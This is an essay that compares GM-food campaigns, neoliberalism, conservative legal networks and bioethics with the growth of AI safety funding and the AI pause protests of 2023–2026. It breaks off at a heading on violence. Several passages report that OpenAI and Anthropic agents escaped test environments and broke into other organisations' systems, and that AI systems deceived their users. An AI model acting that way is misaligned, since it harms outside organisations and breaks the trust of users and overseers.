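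Shoppers did not seem to mind GM food at first. *What Can the Adoption of GM Foods Teach us* (Mohorčich, 2018) reports that a British tomato paste with a prominent "genetically altered" label outsold its competitors in the summer of 1996. But that March, after years of official assurances that beef was safe, the British government had announced that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE, or mad cow disease. American GM soya, mixed with ordinary soya, arrived in Europe the same year, and in February 1997 scientists in Edinburgh announced that they had cloned Dolly the sheep. BSE and Dolly had nothing to do with GM food, but they made people less willing to trust experts who said it was safe.

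Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM food rose from 46% to 65% in France and from 51% to 81% in Greece. In Britain it rose from a third to about half. It barely changed in the Netherlands, where it was low, or in Austria, where it was already 69%.

Activists then put pressure on supermarkets. In March 1998 the British chain Iceland said it would remove GM ingredients from its own-brand food, and by the spring of 1999 nearly every large European chain had followed. Mohorčich attributes this to the structure of the industry. A few large chains competed hard on quality, so each feared losing customers, and together they were big enough to dictate terms to suppliers. They could still buy ordinary soya and maize, so giving in cost them little. American farmers who wanted to sell to Europe then had a reason to avoid GM seed.

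Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth supplied sympathetic governments with scientific objections, which helped them slow approvals of GM crops. Several countries banned crops that the EU had already approved. In June 1999 five governments said they would block new approvals, which was enough to halt the approval process. This *de facto* moratorium lasted until the EU approved a GM sweetcorn in May 2004.

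The United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the moratorium at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003. In 2006 a WTO panel ruled that the EU had caused undue delay and that national bans lacked proper risk assessments. The panel did not rule on whether GM food was safe, and it did not reject the EU's right to require approval. The ruling made little difference to what farmers grew. In 2015 the EU let member states ban GM cultivation without giving scientific reasons, and more than half banned it in all or part of their territory. Europe still imports millions of tonnes of GM soya a year to feed its animals. The campaign was therefore much more successful at keeping GM crops out of European fields than out of the food system.

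### Why the protests worked, and what carries over to AI

Charlie Harrison, who estimated how much protest changed Reagan's nuclear policy, spent 70 to 80 hours on the history of GM crops and surveyed six historians. Harrison wanted to know whether protests could lead to an American pause in AI development, and chose GM crops partly because they were a profitable new technology that met strong opposition even though they had not caused a disaster.

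Harrison credits a combination of causes. Many Europeans were already uneasy about GM food, and the trigger events gave prepared groups an audience. Green parties and other allies held office in several countries. Because national governments could act separately, activists needed to win over only a few of them before companies began asking for common European rules. The protesters also used many tactics, from dressing as superheroes to destroying test crops. The number of field trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002.

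Harrison found no large marches against GM food in these years and concluded that small protests can be enough. But more than 1.2 million Austrians, about a fifth of the electorate, signed a petition against genetic engineering in 1997. Small protests may have worked partly because politicians could already see how many voters agreed with the protesters.

Harrison and Mohorčich also disagree about how press coverage affected public opinion. Mohorčich cites research which found that people became more negative as coverage increased, whatever its tone, while Harrison thinks the tone mattered more than the amount. An AI campaigner who agreed with Mohorčich would seek any publicity, while one who agreed with Harrison would be more careful.

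The American experience supports Mohorčich's explanation about buyers. Activists failed to stop GM maize and soya, which mostly go into animal feed and processed ingredients. But farmers gave up a GM potato after restaurant chains worried about campaigns against their chips, and activists also helped to keep GM wheat off the market. They succeeded where a few nervous companies sold the product directly to the public. But Harris notes that the Sentience Institute's study does not rank the causes.

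Some of these causes apply to AI better than others. Harrison thought that public worry, press interest in small protests and the chance of trigger events all favoured AI campaigners. But no party in power supported a pause in 2023, when Harrison was writing. Boycotts also looked weak because AI companies did not rely on short-term profit, gave many products away and sold to customers in almost every industry. If an American state restricted training, companies might just move to another state. Harrison also judged that the biotech industry had lobbied harder than AI companies, but that comparison became outdated as AI companies spent more on politics.

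The most important difference between GM crops and AI is probably how much consumers benefit. GM crops lowered farmers' costs but gave European shoppers almost nothing, so shoppers lost little by refusing them. Many people use AI every day and like it. Harrison points out that a pause on training new models would leave them the ones they have, but users who expect the next model to be better would still feel they were giving something up.

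Harrison advised AI protesters to talk less about probabilities and more about injustice, such as a few executives taking risks on everyone's behalf. This would probably attract more people. But the GM campaign also shows the danger of this advice, because activists used anger at companies such as Monsanto to win restrictions that most experts now think were unjustified. When a reader objected that the restrictions had been a mistake, Harrison agreed that Europe had over-regulated GM crops.

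### The cost, and Golden Rice

In 2014 Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim combined the results of 147 studies and found that GM crops had raised yields by an average of 22% and cut chemical pesticide use by 37%, with larger gains in poorer countries. European opposition also affected Africa and Asia, where governments worried that they would lose European customers if they grew GM crops, and in 2002 Zambia refused GM maize as food aid during a severe shortage.

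Golden Rice is the best-known example of the harm that delay may cause. Scientists in Switzerland and Germany announced it in 2000. It contains beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Lack of vitamin A blinds and kills many young children in poor countries. Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that India alone had lost at least 1.4 million years of healthy life over the previous decade because approval of the rice was delayed. People sometimes misquote this figure as 1.4 million deaths.

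The estimate assumes that farmers could have grown the rice from about 2002. Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover argued in 2016 that the rice was not ready. The first version contained too little beta-carotene, a much better one came only in 2005, and in later trials the rice yielded less than the varieties farmers already had. Activists wrecked a test plot in the Philippines in 2013, but Stone and Glover did not think protest explained the delay. Ingo Potrykus, one of the rice's inventors, blamed regulation, which made each step of the breeding slower and more expensive. Activists had helped bring about that regulation, so they may be partly to blame even for technical delays.

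The 1.4 million figure is therefore probably too high an estimate of the harm protest did. The evidence is clearer for recent years. The Philippines approved Golden Rice for farmers in 2021, and in April 2024 a court there revoked the permit after Greenpeace and a farmers' group sued.

Europe has been slow to change its rules. In 2018 the EU's top court ruled that the old GM law covered plants made with newer gene-editing methods, even when breeders had added no foreign DNA. In December 2025 negotiators for the European Parliament and national governments agreed to treat many of these plants much like conventional ones and to keep the stricter rules for other GM crops. The NIH had begun relaxing its guidelines within three years because an expert committee could revise them as evidence came in, whereas EU governments needed votes from politicians whose constituents still disliked GM food.

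### The warning about mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating "mirror life", organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural ones. They feared that mirror bacteria could evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants. The scientists thought it would take at least a decade to make one. They recommended that nobody try without strong evidence that it would be safe, and asked funders not to pay for attempts. They did not object to research on mirror-image molecules, which may be useful as medicines.

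The authors included two Nobel laureates and several people who had hoped to create mirror cells. One was Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who gave up that goal after learning about the risks. Effective altruists also had a part in the warning. Open Philanthropy helped pay for the work behind it, and Kevin Esvelt, a co-author at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has spoken at effective altruism conferences. A new charity, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, was formed to continue the discussions.

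Scientists quickly took up the subject of mirror cells. Participants at the 2025 Asilomar meeting issued an appeal about them, and the Pasteur Institute in Paris and the University of Manchester hosted conferences on them that year. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating them, though its recommendation does not bind any government.

Cobb, who thinks people should debate a technology before it is commercialized, is too pessimistic in claiming that it is too late to do much once large financial interests are involved. European activists beat the companies that sold GM seed, even though world sales had reached $2.3 billion by 1999. But hardly any European farmers were growing the crops yet, and the activists' American allies, who faced an industry with many farmers behind it, won much less.

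Mirror life is still at the stage when restraint is easiest. As with recombinant DNA in 1974, few laboratories could attempt it, most of them depend on grants, and no company earns money from it. But the proposed restraint goes further than Berg's moratorium, which ended within months, after which scientists learned from their experiments that the risk was low. A ban on mirror life would have to last indefinitely, while the tools for making it became cheaper and spread to more people. Scientists also disagree about which research on mirror-image molecules would bring a mirror cell too close, and they will have to settle that without making one to test the risk.

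## Movements built by funders and academics

Open Philanthropy helped pay for the work behind the mirror life warning, but it has spent far more on turning AI safety into a field of research. When Muehlhauser looked for precedents in 2016, the closest he found were small groups of scholars and donors who set out to change what experts believed, much as early effective altruists did. One such movement, neoliberalism, came up in discussions of Kerry Vaughan's article "What the EA community can learn from the rise of the neoliberals".

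### Neoliberalism

In August 1938, 26 scholars and writers met in Paris to discuss a book by the American journalist Walter Lippmann. They wanted an alternative to socialism that would also avoid the faults of nineteenth-century laissez-faire, and one of them, Alexander Rüstow, called it neoliberalism. The historian Ben Jackson argues that many early neoliberals thought a free society needed substantial regulation and redistribution, and objected mainly to central planning. The governments that took up neoliberal ideas in the 1980s wanted less regulation and redistribution than these early neoliberals had.

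The Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek published *The Road to Serfdom* in 1944, and *Reader's Digest* printed a short version the next year. One reader, Antony Fisher, asked Hayek whether he should go into politics. Hayek told him to reach intellectuals first, because politicians mostly follow opinions that are already common. Fisher later made a fortune from intensive chicken farming, and in 1955 he helped found the Institute of Economic Affairs, a London think tank that influenced Margaret Thatcher.

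In 1947 Hayek started the Mont Pèlerin Society, a private club whose members debated each other and left campaigning to other groups. Hayek wanted neoliberals to spend decades winning over academics, journalists and think-tank staff, and to describe an ideal society even if no politician would vote for it yet. For most of the next 25 years, the British and American governments moved away from neoliberal policies.

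In the 1970s, inflation and unemployment were high at the same time, which the Keynesian economists who advised most governments struggled to explain. Economists trained at the University of Chicago remade Chile's economy for the dictatorship that took power there in 1973. Paul Volcker became head of the US Federal Reserve in 1979, the year Thatcher took office, and Ronald Reagan won the presidency in 1980.

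Left-of-centre governments had begun to change course before Thatcher and Reagan took office, so the neoliberals' success is weaker evidence than it seems for Open Philanthropy's bet on preparing for an opening. President Carter, a Democrat, deregulated the airlines and appointed Volcker, and Britain's Labour government adopted targets for the money supply in 1976. Perhaps neoliberal ideas had already reached the movement's opponents, as Hayek intended, or inflation would have pushed any government towards some of these policies. Inflation doesn't explain why Britain later sold its telephone company, so having detailed proposals ready probably mattered more for such reforms.

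Muehlhauser thinks the biggest reason for neoliberalism's success may be that it benefited large companies and rich people, who could afford to promote it. In *Response*, a reply to reviewers of his book on conservative lawyers, the political scientist Teles (2009) doubts that money explains the success of the American right. He found that only one of the 100 American foundations with the most assets, the Bradley Foundation at number 83, actively supported conservative research and advocacy. He adds that companies want different things and that many profit from government.

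A list of large foundations omits direct corporate donations, so it only partly answers the objection. Companies already disliked taxes and regulation in 1955, when neoliberals had little influence, which suggests that business interests alone were not enough to make neoliberals influential. But Southworth (2005), in *Conservative Lawyers and the Contest over the Meaning of "Public Interest Law"*, describes a substantial rise in business support for conservative policy groups in the mid to late 1970s, when the economy was weak and companies were resisting new regulations. The money and the crises came at about the same time, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

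### Conservative lawyers change their strategy

American conservatives were also trying to win back the law. According to the Claremont Review of Books's review of Teles's book, law schools expanded their full-time teaching staff by nearly 250% from 1962 to 1977, as law students were moving left. Meanwhile, the Ford Foundation was funding liberal law firms, including environmental ones. Business leaders responded by setting up their own regional firms, which mostly wrote briefs supporting one side in other people's cases.

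These firms achieved little, partly because their donors did not always support free markets. When the Mountain States Legal Foundation challenged a government-created monopoly, its most important funder, the brewer Joseph Coors, quit its board.

In 1980 the Scaife Foundation, a conservative funder, commissioned a report from the lawyer Michael Horowitz. Critics had said that business interests dominated the conservative firms. In a memo that Southworth quotes, Horowitz called this "unhappily not wide of the mark" for many of them. He wanted the firms to specialise in issues instead of regions, move close to Washington, depend less on business and stop treating briefs as achievements. He thought they also needed idealistic young lawyers, who would join only if conservatism seemed morally admirable. The Lever quotes his hope that conservatives could "redefine what is moral in law".

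The report persuaded many conservative foundations to move their money. They supported newer firms, including the Institute for Justice, which two veterans of the older firms founded in 1991. It represented Black hairdressers and taxi drivers struggling with licensing rules. In 2005 it lost a Supreme Court case about a Connecticut city that was taking people's homes for private development. The ruling was so unpopular that most states considered new laws, but Teles accepts that almost all the laws they passed were useless, because property developers had far more influence in the states than the institute did. This fits Somin's main conclusion from Teles's book, in *Lessons from the Rise of Legal Conservatism* (2009), that public demand changes the law only when there are also trained advocates and organisations to act on it.

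### Henry Manne's seminars

Law and economics, the study of how legal rules affect people's incentives, did much better than the early law firms. It developed at the University of Chicago in the 1940s and 1950s, when hardly anyone else was applying economics to most areas of law. Douglas Baird, later dean of Chicago's law school, recalled that "doing great work was easy". He said he got tenure for pointing out to bankruptcy lawyers that a dollar today is worth more than a dollar tomorrow.

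Henry Manne, a law professor and persistent fundraiser, taught economics to other law professors and, from 1976, to federal judges. The judges' course was free and lasted two weeks at a beachside hotel, and judges could bring their families. Companies and pro-business foundations paid much of the cost. The lecturers included Milton Friedman and the more liberal Paul Samuelson, though one regular instructor said, "A liberal economist teaching supply and demand is hardly dangerous". By 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended.

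Teles thinks Manne's courses mattered more for removing a stigma from law and economics than for persuading people. Many law professors had considered the field slightly disreputable, which was harder to believe once federal judges were spending weeks studying it.

The courses also seem to have changed how judges ruled. Ash, Chen and Naidu (2026), in *Ideas Have Consequences*, could test this because the course took judges on a first-come, first-served basis and often had more applicants than places. They compared each judge's decisions before and after the course, using colleagues who had not attended to account for wider changes over time. After the course, judges used more economic language, ruled against regulatory agencies more often and gave harsher criminal sentences. They can't completely rule out that some judges signed up when their views were already changing, but this is still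 unusually good evidence that field-building had counterfactual impact.

It is also a warning about unintended effects. Companies with an interest in how courts treat regulation paid for judges to spend two weeks at the beach, and some defendants may have gone to prison as a result. Most of the donors probably weren't thinking about criminal sentences.

The John M. Olin Foundation then brought law and economics into the elite law schools. Once Chicago, Yale and Harvard had programmes, other schools wanted their own, and eight more got them between 1986 and 1989. Olin and other conservative foundations spent at least $4.45 million on this from 1985 to 1989, but they did not fully control what they funded. Claremont Review of Books calls law and economics both the most successful part of the movement and the least reliably conservative.

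### The Federalist Society and the danger of copying

In 1982 conservative law students held a conference at Yale with a $15,000 grant. They used its success to start the Federalist Society, a network of student chapters. By the end of that summer the student leaders knew staff at the Olin, Bradley and Scaife foundations, whose money the society relied on in its early years, according to the Urban Institute. By 2015 the society had chapters at every accredited American law school, 10,000 student members, 60,000 members in its lawyers' division and a budget of about $16 million, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Birth of the Federalist Society*.

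The society mainly organises debates. It doesn't take positions or endorse judges, because doing so would soon have divided its libertarians, religious conservatives and business lawyers. But its members got to know each other, and officials in Republican governments knew where to find recruits. All three of President Trump's first-term Supreme Court appointees had ties to the society, and in 2022, forty years after the Yale conference, they helped end the constitutional right to abortion. This also took luck, since three seats became vacant in one presidential term.

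Teles warns against copying such organisations. The first conservative law firms copied liberal ones without understanding why those had worked, and in the early 2000s liberals made the same mistake with conservative think tanks. He blames the belief that one's opponents always had a detailed plan and endless money, which he calls the "myth of diabolical competence". Donors have since founded societies modelled on the Federalist Society for students of business, medicine and foreign policy. The Federalist Society worked partly because conservative law students felt alone among liberal professors, and business students who like free markets may not feel alone in that way.

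Teles does think some lessons carry over. Conservatives improved because they were willing to read a harsh report on their own failures, and most of the change then came from new organisations. Their foundations also made many small bets and put more money into whatever worked. They chose people they trusted and let them work without asking for narrow measures of success.

That advice appeals to funders of long-term research, who have little to measure. But Teles drew it from a movement that succeeded, and historians probably write less about foundations that trusted the wrong people. Effective altruists made that mistake with Sam Bankman-Fried, one of their largest donors, whom they trusted until his cryptocurrency exchange collapsed. He later received a 25-year prison sentence for fraud.

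### How outsiders took over medical ethics

Until the 1960s, doctors mostly decided what was ethical in American medicine. Then dialysis and heart transplants raised questions that medical training did not answer, such as who should get a scarce dialysis machine. In 1972 Americans learned that government researchers in Tuskegee, Alabama, had left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades.

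The medical profession was not ready to respond. Muehlhauser relies on Robert Baker, a historian of medical ethics, who found that the American Medical Association had left ethical questions to each doctor's judgement since 1903. In a 1972 survey, none of the 94 medical schools that replied required a course in medical ethics.

Philosophers, theologians and lawyers filled the gap, and some of them began to call themselves bioethicists. The Kennedy Foundation paid to set up the Kennedy Institute of Ethics in 1971, and within three years it had 20 full-time scholars. When government commissions and courts needed advice on research ethics or life support, bioethicists had already studied these questions. By 1984, 84% of medical schools required an ethics course. Doctors had written no suitable textbooks, so students learned from *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, by two philosophers connected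 with the institute.

Muehlhauser estimates that early funders spent $10–20 million on bioethics from the late 1960s through the 1970s and thinks they probably played a major role in transforming medical ethics. The field would probably have grown much more slowly without them, though this is hard to know.

Baker's comparison with Europe helps to explain why so little money had such a large effect. New medical technology caused just as many moral problems there, but European medical associations had kept their authority over ethics. The Dutch association negotiated rules on euthanasia with the legal authorities, and bioethicists had no say in any major decision. Doctors did lose some authority in Britain, where in 1982 the government chose a philosopher, Mary Warnock, to lead its inquiry into IVF and embryo research. Even so, American funders seem to have been lucky to find a subject that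 doctors had neglected.

The first people to fill such a gap can also have influence that is hard to undo. Early bioethicists tended to be more cautious about new medical technology than doctors were, and the laws and rulings they influenced still have a large effect, even though bioethicists now hold a wider range of views.

### Cryonics and nanotechnology

Cryonics is the practice of preserving people at very low temperatures after they die, in the hope that future doctors can revive them. Molecular nanotechnology is a proposal to build tiny machines that assemble objects atom by atom. Both had determined supporters and some philanthropic money, but grew very slowly. In the first fifty years of cryonics, companies preserved only about 250 people.

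Muehlhauser noticed that advocates of nanotechnology and cryonics went to the public before they had done much technical work. Eric Drexler published a popular book on nanotechnology in 1986, six years before his technical one. Advocates were also dismissive of the scientists whose help they most needed. Nanotechnology needed chemists, and cryonics needed cryobiologists, who study life at low temperatures. Those scientists resented the publicity, and some wrongly suspected that it had brought in a lot of money. According to one cryonicist, who may be biased, cryobiologists changed their society's rules to keep cryonicists out and threatened to boycott the only company that sold suitable storage vessels. When the American government began spending heavily on nanotechnology in the 2000s, most of the money went to chemistry and materials science, and Drexler had little part in it.

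A simpler explanation for the slow growth of both fields is that their central claims were weak. In 2001, the Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued that the "fingers" of an atom-placing machine would be too fat and too sticky to work. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. Muehlhauser accepts that doubts about feasibility may fully explain the slow growth.

Law and economics somewhat supports this explanation, because its scholars could be just as rude. Baird recalled that Richard Posner and others would study family law for six weeks and then write articles saying the specialists had got everything wrong. He joked that the specialists would reply that they were only 80% wrong. Posner's field grew anyway, because he and his colleagues had arguments that other lawyers could check and often had to accept. Disdain for neighbouring fields probably does the most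 harm to people who don't yet have results to show.

### AI safety as a field

AI safety started out more like nanotechnology. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the danger famous with *Superintelligence* in 2014, when there was still little technical work on it, and the computer scientist Andrew Ng compared such worries to fearing overpopulation on Mars. In 2016 *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by researchers at Google, OpenAI and elsewhere, turned some of the fears into problems that ordinary machine-learning researchers could work on. Later AI systems showed some of the predicted faults, such as deceiving their users, so researchers could study them directly, whereas nanotechnologists never had an assembler to experiment on.

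The field has grown quickly. About 1,100 people worked full-time at AI safety organisations in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022, excluding many people in universities. At the three main machine-learning conferences, safety papers rose from 0.3% of accepted papers in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, though the boundary between safety and other research is unclear. Only about one in six of the 2026 papers had a clear link to a known safety organisation or funder. Most of the growth now comes from researchers outside the network that effective altruists built, a sign that the subject has become respectable.

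So there was room in academia for AI safety, as there was for law and economics. But whereas American doctors neglected medical ethics, AI companies employ many of the best-known safety researchers. Even so, staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic helped to write at most about a tenth of the safety papers at those conferences. Because the companies work on safety themselves, they are more like Europe's medical associations, and outsiders may find it harder to take authority from them.

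Funding for AI safety is plentiful. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to it in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). By comparison, the John A. Hartford Foundation spent $451 million over about thirty years building up American geriatric medicine. Coefficient Giving says its main limit is now staff time.

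Hayek's followers waited about forty years, but Coefficient Giving thinks that AI powerful enough to transform society may arrive within a few years. In one case, just 12 days after the first conversation, it approved $10 million for a new institute where leading mathematicians would work on AI safety. Such speed makes sense if time is short, but money can't shorten the years it takes to train a professor or to change what a profession believes. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. This fits Teles's advice to trust people, but it leaves fewer chances to notice a mistake.

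The last condition, that an interest group benefits, holds for only part of the field. AI companies gain from research that makes their products more reliable, and they pay for a lot of it. They have much less reason to support limits on what they can build. The neoliberal strategy may therefore work well for technical safety research but badly for winning such limits, since funders would be pushing against business.

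The field's funders are also becoming more dependent on AI companies. Coefficient Giving's main donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, were early investors in Anthropic. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that they moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally. When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, its seven founders' pledge to give away 80% of their equity was worth $112 billion, though nobody knows how much will go to AI safety. Coefficient Giving has been looking for other donors, and directed more than $200 million from them in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*.

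In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on what those companies are worth. For example, Coefficient Giving funds Redwood Research, a nonprofit that OpenAI brought in after OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Nothing suggests that Redwood was lenient with OpenAI. But a grantmaking nonprofit that holds AI shares would lose money if its grantees persuaded a government to slow the industry down, and Coors's resignation shows how a donor may react to a smaller conflict.

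The Ford Foundation had a similar conflict in the early 1970s. It funded environmental lawyers while it still owned shares in the Ford Motor Company, which had to meet new limits on car exhaust. It kept funding the lawyers and sold the last of its Ford shares in 1974.

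## Campaigns on AI risk since 2023

Before 2023, people who worried about catastrophic risk from AI rarely campaigned in public. Those who wanted to influence policy mostly worked as researchers, government advisers or company staff, and the field's funders paid for that kind of work. A few people began protesting in 2023. By late 2026 they were part of a much wider backlash against AI, and most of the people involved had no connection with effective altruism.

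### The inside game

The insiders won a lot at first. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that made developers of the most powerful models share their safety test results with the government. The next month Britain set up the AI Safety Institute, later renamed the AI Security Institute, which hired researchers from leading companies to test new models. Other governments founded similar bodies. The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024. According to Transformer, safety advocates working inside regulatory bodies had pushed for the Act's rules on transparency and on red-teaming, or deliberately trying to make a model misbehave.

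Some of these gains did not last. President Trump cancelled Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025, and his administration later removed "safety" from the American institute's name. Insiders like executive orders because a president can issue one without Congress, but the next president can cancel it just as easily. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a fairly mild safety bill in 2024, after most large AI companies opposed it, and signed a weaker one a year later.

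The EU moved to delay parts of its Act but kept the rules for general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to inspect these models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had got out of test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act exempts such testing as research. But European officials could consider acting within months of the break-ins because they already had a law, while the United States had no comparable federal one. Open Philanthropy had anticipated this kind of opening when it paid people to prepare proposals in advance.

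### The first protests

PauseAI, founded in 2023, wants governments to halt the development of the most advanced AI until it can be made safe. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reports that only two people came to its first British protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office. In autumn 2023 it held protests in several countries and planned another at Bletchley Park, where governments were meeting to discuss AI safety (Campaign for AI Safety, 2023). PauseAI forbids its members to break the law. Stop AI, a smaller American group, favours civil disobedience, and its members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices.

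In 2025 a handful of activists in the San Francisco area, Britain and India went on hunger strike outside AI companies. Michael Trazzi, who fasted outside DeepMind for a week, told Transformer that he took the idea from Gandhi. He had been to a short PauseAI protest and thought companies respond only to people who come back every day and are "actually being annoying". The strikes got some press coverage, but no company agreed to stop. Gandhi's fasts worked partly because he was the most famous man in India, and the authorities feared what would happen if he died. Hardly anyone had heard of the AI hunger strikers, so the companies could wait them out.

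Trazzi then organised a protest called Stop the AI Race outside Anthropic's office in March 2026. The protesters asked company heads to promise to pause if all the other companies did. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* puts the crowd at a few dozen to a couple of hundred people, mostly earnest white men.

A new group called Pull the Plug joined PauseAI for a march in London on 28 February 2026. One of its two founders, Frieda Lurken, had also co-founded Extinction Rebellion, and the group borrowed that movement's demand for citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people meet to decide policy. PauseAI (2026) said that more than 300 people marched. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* gives 300 at the peak, and adds that Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day, including a discussion afterwards. But in Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES*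 (2026), a volunteer remembered marching with "thousands". The lower figures are more believable, since the organisers had no reason to undercount their own march.

### September 2026 and after

The campaign's trigger event came in September 2026. Over the summer, AI companies had disclosed that their agents had hacked real organisations during tests. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher who stayed at Anthropic, personally estimated the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI within days, according to Foot.

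Far fewer people turned up in person. On 17 September, about two dozen came to a Stop the AI Race rally outside a large technology conference (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*).

A broader coalition, Irreplaceable, next called a national walkout for 20 October under the slogan "Freeze AI Now". Climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions had founded it in August, and its partners included the Women's March, the climate group Sunrise Movement and a large nurses' union. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* cited the million people who filled Central Park in 1982 to demand a nuclear freeze and said that Washington and Moscow then "stepped back from the brink", but did not mention that neither country froze its weapons.

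Rallies took place in 50 cities and campuses, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026), but only about two dozen people came to the one outside OpenAI. News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026) describes dozens of students at one New York campus. If those two sites were typical, between 1,000 and 2,000 people took part nationally, though some big cities may have drawn many more.

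The London marches kept growing, at least until the end of November. *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi* (Anadolu Ajansı) reports that hundreds of people joined PauseAI's march to Downing Street on 21 November, while *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) gives about 1,000. Two weeks later, Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion led hundreds more along a similar route. If the higher November figure is right, PauseAI's London crowds more than tripled in nine months. At that rate they would need more than four years to reach a million, which is too slow for campaigners who expect dangerous AI before then.

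### Who is an effective altruist

Effective altruists built much of the AI safety field but run few of the protest groups. PauseAI is the protest group closest to effective altruism. Holly Elmore worked at Rethink Priorities, an effective altruist research organisation, before starting PauseAI US, and Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK has spent three years trying to get the AI safety community to oppose the race between AI companies. But PauseAI is independent and often critical. Felix de Simone, its American organising director, complained to Transformer that some people in AI safety still see certain AI companies as "good guys". De Simone used to work in environmental policy and thinks climate campaigners learned long ago not to trust what an industry says about itself.

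Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* brought the extinction argument to a wider audience. Both writers come from the rationalist community, which overlaps with EA. Irreplaceable, Pull the Plug, Extinction Rebellion and the many local groups fighting data centres grew out of other movements or local disputes.

### The argument over a mass movement

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, made the fullest case against mass campaigning in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* in September 2025. He thinks useful demands change too quickly for a popular movement to keep up. A campaign for a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, would have been pointless two years later. Road safety campaigners can count deaths and change their demands when the numbers don't improve, but nobody can see whether the risk of extinction is going up or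 down. So Leicht expects members to drift towards causes that are easier to understand, such as protecting jobs or opposing big technology companies, and he expects politicians to satisfy them with laws that do little for safety.

Leicht also thinks a movement could undermine existing support. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. He thinks senators did this because they believed the public opposition was genuine. The opposition came largely through conservatives such as Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn, and PauseAI played only a small part. If AI safety funders had paid to organise it, the ban's supporters could have called it fake. Leicht accepts that radical groups can help moderate ones when the public sees them as separate, but he doubts that anyone would see safety groups with the same funders as separate. He would prefer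 several narrow groups that each speak for a real constituency, such as artists or young people.

In *Where is the AI safety movement?*, a June 2025 article in Waging Nonviolence, Social Change Lab staff listed five things a movement needs: grievances, trigger events, leaders with a story to tell, resources and political opportunities. They thought the AI safety movement lacked a trigger event and that most people were too fond of their chatbots to be angry. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab told Transformer that climate groups with very different methods had worked well together because they agreed on one overall goal. She also thinks many technical experts underestimate what the public can understand.

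Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that Congress will pass something on AI whether or not safety advocates organise, and that the voters who turn up will decide what is in it. Extinction came last among people's worries about AI in a 2025 poll by the research group Seismic, and Transformer suggests that it may get attention only as part of a larger coalition's agenda. Leicht could use the same poll to argue that such a coalition will forget about extinction.

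The protests of 2026 provide some evidence for each side. Pull The Plug advertised its December march with complaints about misinformation, surveillance, copyright and environmental damage, and did not mention extinction. Protesters outside OpenAI in October carried signs about water. This looks like the drift that Leicht predicted. But Irreplaceable, a coalition led by people from other movements, put extinction warnings from Hubinger and others near the top of its walkout page. Its demand for a freeze was also closer to what PauseAI wants than most of the insiders' proposals had been.

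Leicht's worry about polarisation is harder to judge. De Simone wants PauseAI to appeal to both parties because climate change became so partisan in America, and thinks campaigners must avoid the same outcome "at all costs". The Senate vote of 2025 shows that AI can unite the parties. But most of Irreplaceable's best-known partners are on the left, and a movement that recruits mainly through them may have trouble keeping conservatives.

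### Testing messages

Campaigners have had little experimental evidence about what persuades people to join. Social Change Lab asked for $52,750 on the funding site Manifund to study this. It planned to show each of about 1,600 people in Britain and the United States one of eight messages, on subjects such as job losses, AI in warfare and extinction, and see who would then sign a petition or join a group. At most about 200 people would see each message, so the study could easily miss a difference of ten percentage points. Social Change Lab had earlier found that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat, according to Transformer.

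A larger set of experiments tested the common objection that talking about extinction distracts people from present harms. In a study published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, showed news headlines about AI to 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. They still worried more about present harms than about catastrophe. This suggests that a campaign can talk about both, though reading a headline is very different from spending months in a coalition with members who have other priorities.

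### Violence

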